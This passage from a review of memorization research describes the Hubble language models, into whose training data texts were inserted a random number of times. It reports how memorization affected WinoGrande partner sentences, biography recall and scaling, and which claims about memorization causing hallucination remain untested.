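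### Altered puzzles and the Hubble models

Slightly altered puzzles are closer to the original perturbation test, because only a word or two changes. The best controlled results come from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of open language models built for research on memorization. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text. Each "standard" model has a "perturbed" counterpart trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, test questions and other material. In this study, "perturbation" means the added training text, not a change to a finished model's input.

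The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. Because the choice was random, any difference in how the models handle inserted and omitted texts must come from training or chance.

Some of the inserted questions came from WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses between two words to fill a gap. Many of its sentences have a partner that differs only slightly but has the opposite answer. An invented example is "The ladder did not reach the roof because the ___ was too short", where the answer is "ladder". If "short" becomes "high", the answer is "roof". The perturbed models did worse on the partners of sentences they had trained on than on entirely new sentences. With only two options, each mistake on a partner means the model chose the word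 that was correct in the training version.

When the researchers inserted sentences as multiple-choice questions and then tested them in a different format, as sentences with a gap, the models again did worse than on new sentences, and accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Because the number of copies was random, this is good evidence that memorization caused the errors. But these errors are rigid, like the translations that kept "Damen und Herren", and are not hallucinations like those of 2021.

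Familiar sayings would make a similar test, but the idiom studies described earlier removed only the last word, so they don't show whether a model would still give the usual ending if an earlier word changed.

The results for the inserted biographies match what Allen-Zhu and Li found in much smaller models. Once a biography had appeared 16 times in training, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but much less reliably when the prompt contained only the name. When biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on paraphrased versions did better with the name alone than one trained on exact copies. However, a model trained on paraphrased exam questions still failed to answer the original questions.

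The Hubble results also give mixed evidence on the expectation that the 2021 findings would carry over to larger systems. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a text less strongly than models trained on 100 billion when it was inserted the same number of times. A sentence that occurs once in a huge corpus may therefore be less strongly memorized than one that occurs once in 160,000 pairs. However, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together. Since a larger model tends to increase memorization and a larger corpus tends to reduce it, the fragile set could grow or shrink.

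Researchers could use the Hubble models for a causal test of fragility. They would add one common word to texts that a model had seen and to texts randomly left out of its training data, then compare the failure rates. Because the texts were left out at random, researchers would not have to match them by length or repetition, as in the design proposed for the 2021 data. Comparing texts with different numbers of copies, from 0 to 256, would show whether the risk rises gradually or jumps. The main obstacle is that the Hubble models learned from English text and are not translators. A test of hallucinations would need either a translation model with sentence pairs inserted into its training data or another task in which the output must follow the input, such as summarizing.

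### Tested and untested claims

In large models, researchers have tested how often translations collapse on sentences outside the training data, whether models can recall a memorized text or fact after its wording changes, and whether they repeat an old answer when a puzzle changes. Researchers have not tested the narrower claim from 2021 that a strongly memorized sentence is more likely than others to produce a hallucination after a small change. Methods that detect memorization by its fragility rely on a similar assumption.

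The broader claim, that training on memorized material makes the whole model hallucinate more, is also untested in large language models. The nearest evidence again comes from Hubble, where models trained on WinoGrande sentences did somewhat worse than their standard counterparts on WinoGrande sentences that neither had seen. The harm extended beyond the memorized sentences, but it appeared in only a few of the tests, and the errors were wrong choices between two words rather than hallucinations.
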